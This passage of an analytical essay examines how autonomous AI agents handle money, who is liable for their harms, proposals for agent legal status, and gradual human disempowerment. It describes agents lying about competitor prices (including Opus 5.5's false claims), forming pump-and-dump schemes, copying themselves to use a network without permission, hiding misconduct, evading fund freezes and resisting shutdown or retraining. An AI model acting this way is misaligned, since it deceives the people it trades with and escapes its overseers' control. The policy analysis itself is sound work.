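Freezing works only if someone discovers the harm, finds the right address and persuades the issuer to act while the money is still in a form the issuer can freeze. Suppose a fraudulent agent takes $10,000 in USDC a day and exchanges it for ether every hour. If Circle blocks its address after three days, the agent has taken $30,000, but the freeze catches at most the last hour's income, about $417. Circle can't freeze the rest because ether has no issuer with that power. If the agent had only moved the USDC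 to new addresses, Circle could have followed it through the public record and frozen it there.

Switching to a different stablecoin would help less, because Tether can freeze its coin too. There are plenty of alternatives to USDC, which had only 27% of the market for dollar stablecoins backed by conventional assets in mid-2026, according to PYMNTS's *Circle Wants AI Payments to Create an Entirely New Stablecoin Market*. However, Marino and Juels point out that criminals still launder money through stablecoins, which suggests that issuers often freeze coins too late or not at all.

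If an agent holds ether but its computing and data suppliers accept only USDC or bank cards, it must convert the ether to pay them, and each conversion gives an exchange or an issuer another chance to block the agent's funds. Freezing is therefore a greater threat to a self-funding agent with daily bills than to one that can leave its money untouched for a year.

Many agents' money is much easier to reach than this. With Coinbase's trading service, the funds stay in the customer's own account, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time. Marino and Juels's concern applies best to an agent that alone controls its key and holds a currency without an issuer. If an agent uses USDC, its money is beyond reach only if it acts faster than the people trying to stop it.

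### A lie that stays within budget

Even perfect control over an agent's money would leave much of its behaviour unrestricted. Suppose an agent that runs a shop may spend up to $200 per order and buy only from approved suppliers. It wants 100 bottles of juice from an approved supplier that charges $1.80 a bottle. The agent falsely claims that a competitor charges $1.40. The supplier matches that price, and the agent pays $140 instead of $180.

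None of the limits in this section would stop the order, even though the supplier loses $40 to a lie. The order is $60 below the cap, and the supplier is on the list. A person asked to approve it would see a good price, and so would a second signer. The escrow releases the money because the bottles arrive, and the supplier knows whose agent it dealt with.

A tighter cap could even make lying more attractive. With a limit of $150, an honest agent could buy only 83 bottles at $1.80 each. If its operator insists on 100 bottles, the agent has to find a real discount or make one up.

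*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), divides an agent's payment into intent (working out what to buy), authorisation (getting permission to pay) and settlement (moving the money). Caps, lists and signatures govern authorisation, but the false quote comes earlier, in an email that doesn't pass through the payment system. Spending limits also fail to prevent price-fixing, because it increases what an agent earns, not what it pays.

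An operator would have to check the agent's messages as well as its payments to catch the lie. Andon Labs identified some of Opus 5.5's false claims by comparing its emails with the prices in its own records. A program could make the same comparison before an email is sent and block any competitor's price that does not match a stored quote. Vaguer claims, such as a false promise of large future orders, would be harder to check. The operator would also need a reason to install the program, since the $40 discount goes to the operator.

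## Liability, legal identity and the design of markets for agents

An operator who might have to pay for an agent's lies would have a reason to install that program. Liability is a weak remedy for a $40 lie, because few suppliers would go to court over so little. It matters more when an agent causes a large loss, but the victim needs to find someone who is legally responsible and can afford to pay.

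### Who answers for an agent today

Courts do not treat AI software as a legal actor. Qu and colleagues note that courts usually assign responsibility to its developer, deployer or operator. The law on contracts is fairly settled. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. An operator whose agent agrees to pay too much for a coin will therefore usually have to honour the deal.

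Responsibility for other losses is less certain. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that few laws make people liable for acts they could not foresee or prevent. Someone who appoints a human agent normally answers only for acts within the authority they gave or appeared to give. An operator who tells an AI agent to "go make $1 million" has set almost no limits, so a court would struggle to decide which trades exceeded them.

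Laws that depend on intent can also be hard to apply to agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a study in which trading agents developed a pump-and-dump scheme (pushing up a price, then selling to latecomers) without being asked to. US securities-fraud law generally requires proof that someone meant to deceive or was reckless, which would be hard to establish against an operator who knew nothing about the scheme. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) forbids orders that are likely to give misleading signals about a cryptocurrency's price, unless the trader had a legitimate reason. Because this rule concerns an order's effect, it fits unplanned manipulation better.

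Other recent rules cover only part of the problem. Wu reports that the SEC and the CFTC issued joint guidance in March 2026 that sorts crypto tokens into five categories. The guidance helps establish which rules apply to the coin an agent trades, but not who is responsible for the agent. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the provider that develops an AI system and the deployer that uses it. Wu concludes that existing rules can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but leave unresolved the case of an anonymous developer using decentralised computing.

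Victims may also sue the company that made the model. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product-liability case to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide, without deciding whether they were liable. A new EU directive on defective products, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed private data, so it would do little for someone who lost money in a trade. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused a loss.

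### An agent that cannot pay

A judgment-proof party has too little money to pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a party takes too little care, because it would not have to pay for all the harm it may do.

Suppose an operator puts an agent in a limited-liability company whose only asset is the agent's $1,000 wallet. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent makes a mistake that costs other people $50,000. A program that checks its orders would cost $200 a year and reduce that chance to 1%. The program would save other people $500 a year on average, so it is worth buying. But the company can lose only $1,000, so the program saves the company $10 a year, and an operator who cares only about profit will not buy it.

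The operator buys the program only if:

reduction in the chance of harm × money at stake ≥ cost of the program

The money at stake is the smaller of the harm and the most the operator's side can lose. In this example it would have to be at least $20,000.

Shavell also showed that judgment-proof parties engage in too much risky activity. If the agent earns $600 a year, nobody should run it, because the program and the harm still expected with it total $700 a year. Yet the operator can skip the program and keep an average of $580. This resembles gambling with a creditor's money, except that the victim may be a stranger who had no chance to set terms.

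### What a bond, insurance or operator liability changes

A bond is money that the operator deposits in advance to pay for any damage. The table shows what the operator would expect to pay each year under different rules, leaving out administrative costs and the cost of tying up money in a bond:

| Rule | Without the program | With the program | Does the operator buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the $1,000 wallet is at stake | $20 | $210 | No |
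| Wallet and a $10,000 bond | $220 | $310 | No |
| Wallet and a $25,000 bond | $520 | $460 | Yes |
| Full insurance, cheaper with the program | $1,000 | $700 | Yes |
| Full insurance at one price | $1,000 | $1,200 | No |
| Operator liable for everything and able to pay | $1,000 | $700 | Yes |

A small bond compensates victims a little but does not change the operator's choice. The $25,000 bond does change it, though a victim would still recover at most $26,000 of the $50,000. That bond is also expensive for a small operator. If tying up the money costs 4% a year, the bond costs $1,000 a year, which is more than the agent earns.

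Insurance can cover the whole loss without such a large deposit. It would have to be compulsory, because no operator would willingly pay a $1,000 premium to avoid an expected loss of $20. Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can tell whether the program is running and charges less when it is. The insurer would also want to know which model the agent uses, and whether the operator has changed it since taking out the policy.

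Insuring agents is riskier when they run on the same model. An insurer with 1,000 such policies expects 20 claims a year, worth $1 million in total, which the premiums would cover. But if all the agents run on one model and make the same mistake on the same day, the claims could reach $50 million.

Making the operator liable avoids the need for a deposit or an insurer, but only if the operator can pay and the victims can identify it. If victims can trace less than 40% of the losses to the operator, the program saves the operator less than the $200 it costs, so even a rich operator has no financial reason to buy it. Several proposals for giving agents a legal identity start from this problem of identification.

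### Whether an agent should have its own legal status

Arbel and colleagues imagine a household that asks an AI to speed up its internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and the group ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell whose agent approved the connection.

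Arbel and colleagues propose a remedy called the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It would have its own money, a registration number and publicly recorded owners. An AI would act for the company by presenting a digital certificate, and could pass on narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A supplier could check the certificate before accepting an order. Every certified act would count as the company's own, so the company's owners could not later claim that a copy of the agent had exceeded its authority. Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that act in public, and require businesses to check the registration of agents they deal with.

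Qu and colleagues consider a more limited legal status that would give an agent no human-like rights. A court could fine the agent, order it to stop, or let a victim sue it, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that full legal personality could shield operators from liability by leaving the agent to take the blame for harm that benefited the operators. Qu and colleagues would keep some liability for anyone who helps to deploy an agent or profits from it, especially if required safeguards are missing.

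Arbel and colleagues worry less about this danger. They favour limited liability, partly to encourage people to register. Courts can already make owners pay if the owners underfund a company, mix its money with their own or use it to hide fraud. But a court decides this after the harm, and the operator may expect to win. Minimum capital or compulsory insurance would be a more dependable remedy, because an A-corp with only $1,000 would otherwise pose the problem Shavell describes. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept stricter liability if experience showed it was necessary.

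The more controversial part of the proposal is to use penalties to influence the AI systems themselves. Arbel and colleagues argue that owners cannot supervise every decision, since the point of delegating is to avoid having to. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. If it would lose more of these by breaking the law than it would gain, a competent agent will obey, whether or not it has feelings or cares about the law.

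This could work for harms that a court is likely to discover, but it gives an agent no reason to avoid a lie that nobody will detect, and it might give the agent a reason to hide misconduct. The penalty is also limited to what the company owns and could earn in future. If the owner can cheaply register a new A-corp and move the agent into it, even closing the old one is a mild punishment.

Some legal scholars would keep the focus on people. Jack Balkin argued in 2015 that the main question for the law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause harm. Lynn LoPucki has called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime. At the other extreme, Xu would have smart contracts take over the work of courts and an agent's reputation serve as its collateral. But a damaged reputation does not compensate a victim, and an agent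 may lose little from the damage if it can create a new identity.

### Property rights as a reason to cooperate

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein had made a broader case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider a future AI whose goals conflict with ours, so that people would want to switch it off or retrain it and it would have reason to resist. In their model, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack even though both would be better off at peace.

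One argument for letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damage is that these rights could give them a reason not to attack people. An AI with these rights could trade with people repeatedly, and an attack would end that trade. For example, an agent that earns $20 a day needs 50 days to earn $1,000. If stealing $1,000 would end its contracts for good, it gains more by staying honest, provided that it expects to trade for more than 50 days and doesn't discount the future much.

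The argument is weaker if the gains from an attack grow faster than the gains from trade, as they may. An agent that could steal $1 million would need 137 years to earn as much at $20 a day. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that still need what people sell and could not take it. Property also gives an AI more resources to use if it later turns against people. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI with a legal way to earn money has less reason to get it secretly, and that courts can find and seize registered assets. They also expect other agents that profit from a stable legal system to help defend it.

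Governments have not gone nearly this far. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, but the Commission did not propose one. Wyoming and Tennessee allow decentralised autonomous organisations, which are companies that their members govern through software. Arbel and colleagues see these laws as a precedent for the A-corp, though the A-corp would not use a blockchain. Idaho and Utah have instead passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

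### Separating the agent economy from the human one

Legal status determines who pays after something goes wrong, and market rules can limit how far the damage spreads. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with each other. It classifies these economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by their permeability, which is how easily money and problems can pass between them and the human economy.

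Tomašev and colleagues expect a highly permeable economy to emerge by default. Agents' reliance on USDC fits this prediction because people can exchange it for dollars. No company can change the outcome alone, because one that isolates its agents may lose business to a competitor that does not. But a completely sealed economy would be useless, since people could not benefit from the agents' work.

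One proposal is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold currency worth $10 million, and an exchange office converts at most $100,000 of it into dollars a day. If the agents' market crashed in an hour, they could not sell all $10 million in dollar markets that day. But owners might have to wait to withdraw legitimate earnings, and people who held the currency would still lose money. Agents could also get around the limit if lenders elsewhere accepted the currency as security for dollar loans.

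A separate currency would also allow different rules for sharing resources. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount, so that their agents can bid for scarce computing or data on equal terms. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair division is that nobody would prefer another person's share to their own. Equal budgets would stop rich users from outbidding everyone else, but some agents would still be better at bidding than others. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that more capable models negotiate better deals.

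Because agents trade faster than people can supervise, Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. Automated monitors would look for fraud and unusual trading, a second automated system could temporarily freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. To stop a cryptocurrency payment, the freeze would have to happen before the payment is final. Monitors that run on the same model as the agents may also miss the same problems the agents miss.

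They would also treat a group of coordinated agents as a single entity for liability, much as the law treats a company. This would help when one operator's agents divide a harmful task between them. It is less clear which agents belong to the group when competing agents keep prices high without an agreement.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend small, supervised trials, such as having agents manage a university's electricity, before anyone builds such an economy on a large scale. The EU's AI Act already provides for "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies can test AI systems under supervision, though a test of one system would not show how a whole market of agents behaves.

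### Registers, records and licences

Hadfield and Koh approach market design through the institutions people already rely on. Companies must register before they can sue or be sued in court, and lenders can check a borrower's history only because the borrower has a lasting identity. Agents mostly lack this kind of registration and identity. Hadfield and Koh describe making them accountable either by registering every agent to a person or company that answers for it, or by giving the agent legal personality and assets that a court can seize.

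A register would let trading partners look up an agent's past behaviour, but it is hard to know how much to record. A permanent blacklist would punish an agent for breaking a contract even if the breach was accidental or the operator had since replaced the model responsible. Erasing old records would let a reformed agent recover but would also help a dishonest one. Hadfield and Koh cite research in which long records can lead buyers to concentrate on a few established sellers. They also warn that agents might falsify their records, and ask whether agents should be allowed to sell them. If such sales were allowed, a fraudster could buy a good reputation and use it to cheat people.

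They also suggest licences for agents that work in sensitive fields such as law or finance, similar to those for human professionals. The agents might need special training and tests, and have to trade only on approved platforms. The nearest existing rules apply to conventional automated trading. EU investment firms that trade shares by algorithm must notify their regulator and test their programs. Such tests would reveal less about a language model, because its behaviour can depend so much on how its instructions are worded.

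### Losing influence without a takeover

Registers and liability rules depend on people staying in charge of the economy as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this control even if no AI tries to seize it.

The argument starts with why the economy mostly produces what people want. In the United States, wages and other pay for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence protects people's interests even when nobody is trying to.

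If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human workers or careful human oversight will lose business to one that does not. Each company has a good reason to switch, but together they reduce the income and influence of the people they used to depend on. Companies that profit from the change can then spend some of their profits on lobbying against limits. This resembles selection by profit among agents, but it also acts on companies and governments. It could happen even if agents had no money of their own, since companies could own every AI system involved.

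Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may become richer while controlling less of the economy. Suppose people direct $70 of every $100 spent today and AI systems direct the other $30. If human spending grows by 2% a year and AI spending by 20%, then after 20 years people spend $104 and AI systems about $1,150. People are almost 50% richer, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to about 8%. In the absolute form, AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

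Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If buyers cannot reliably distinguish normal machines from "mutants" that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model shows that ordinary market prices may not prevent this outcome, but not how likely it is. People would have strong reasons to look for better ways to identify the mutants.

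### Whether people could live off what they own

One economic reply is that people would own the machines and could live without jobs on shares, rent or government payments, much as pensioners do now. Arbel and colleagues add that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This would address the worry about income if ownership were widespread and property rights remained secure.

Critics doubt both conditions. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares the situation to the industrial revolution, when factory owners quickly overtook landowners because the new kind of capital earned more and was easier to expand. Today's shareholders might similarly own the wrong assets. The speaker in an interview published by Wilbin compares future human owners to kings who once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Others might stop respecting the property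 rights of people who produce nothing and make no decisions. The interview also includes the counterargument that supporting people would be very cheap for such a rich economy, and describes the loss of those rights as "not a foregone conclusion".

Economists also disagree about wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that income from work can hold up even as automation approaches 100% of tasks, if AI makes the remaining human work productive enough or if the stock of machines and other capital grows fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by contrast, the share of income that goes to owners of capital approaches 100%. Both results can hold, because workers' total income can rise while their share falls if the economy grows enough. For example, 60% of a $100 economy is $60, while 1% of a $10,000 economy is $100. Workers would be better off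 with the $100 unless necessities became much more expensive, but they would still have lost most of their economic influence.

The forecast also depends on continued progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that this progress will be uninterrupted. If job losses or failing institutions caused an economic crisis, companies might stop investing in AI long before it replaced most workers.

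Competition may even push companies to automate more than their owners would like. In the model from *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), competing firms automate so much that both owners and workers end up worse off than if the firms had cooperated. This could happen, for example, if a firm keeps all the savings from replacing a worker, while most of the worker's lost spending hurts other firms. If the model is right, owners and workers would both gain from a policy that slowed automation somewhat, which should make such a policy easier to pass than one that only takes from owners.

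Kulveit and colleagues are less optimistic about relying on governments. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits no longer depends on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to listen to them. Taxing those profits to protect people's incomes could therefore weaken their political influence. If this argument is right, people would have a better chance of securing a lasting legal claim to the profits while employers and governments still need their work.
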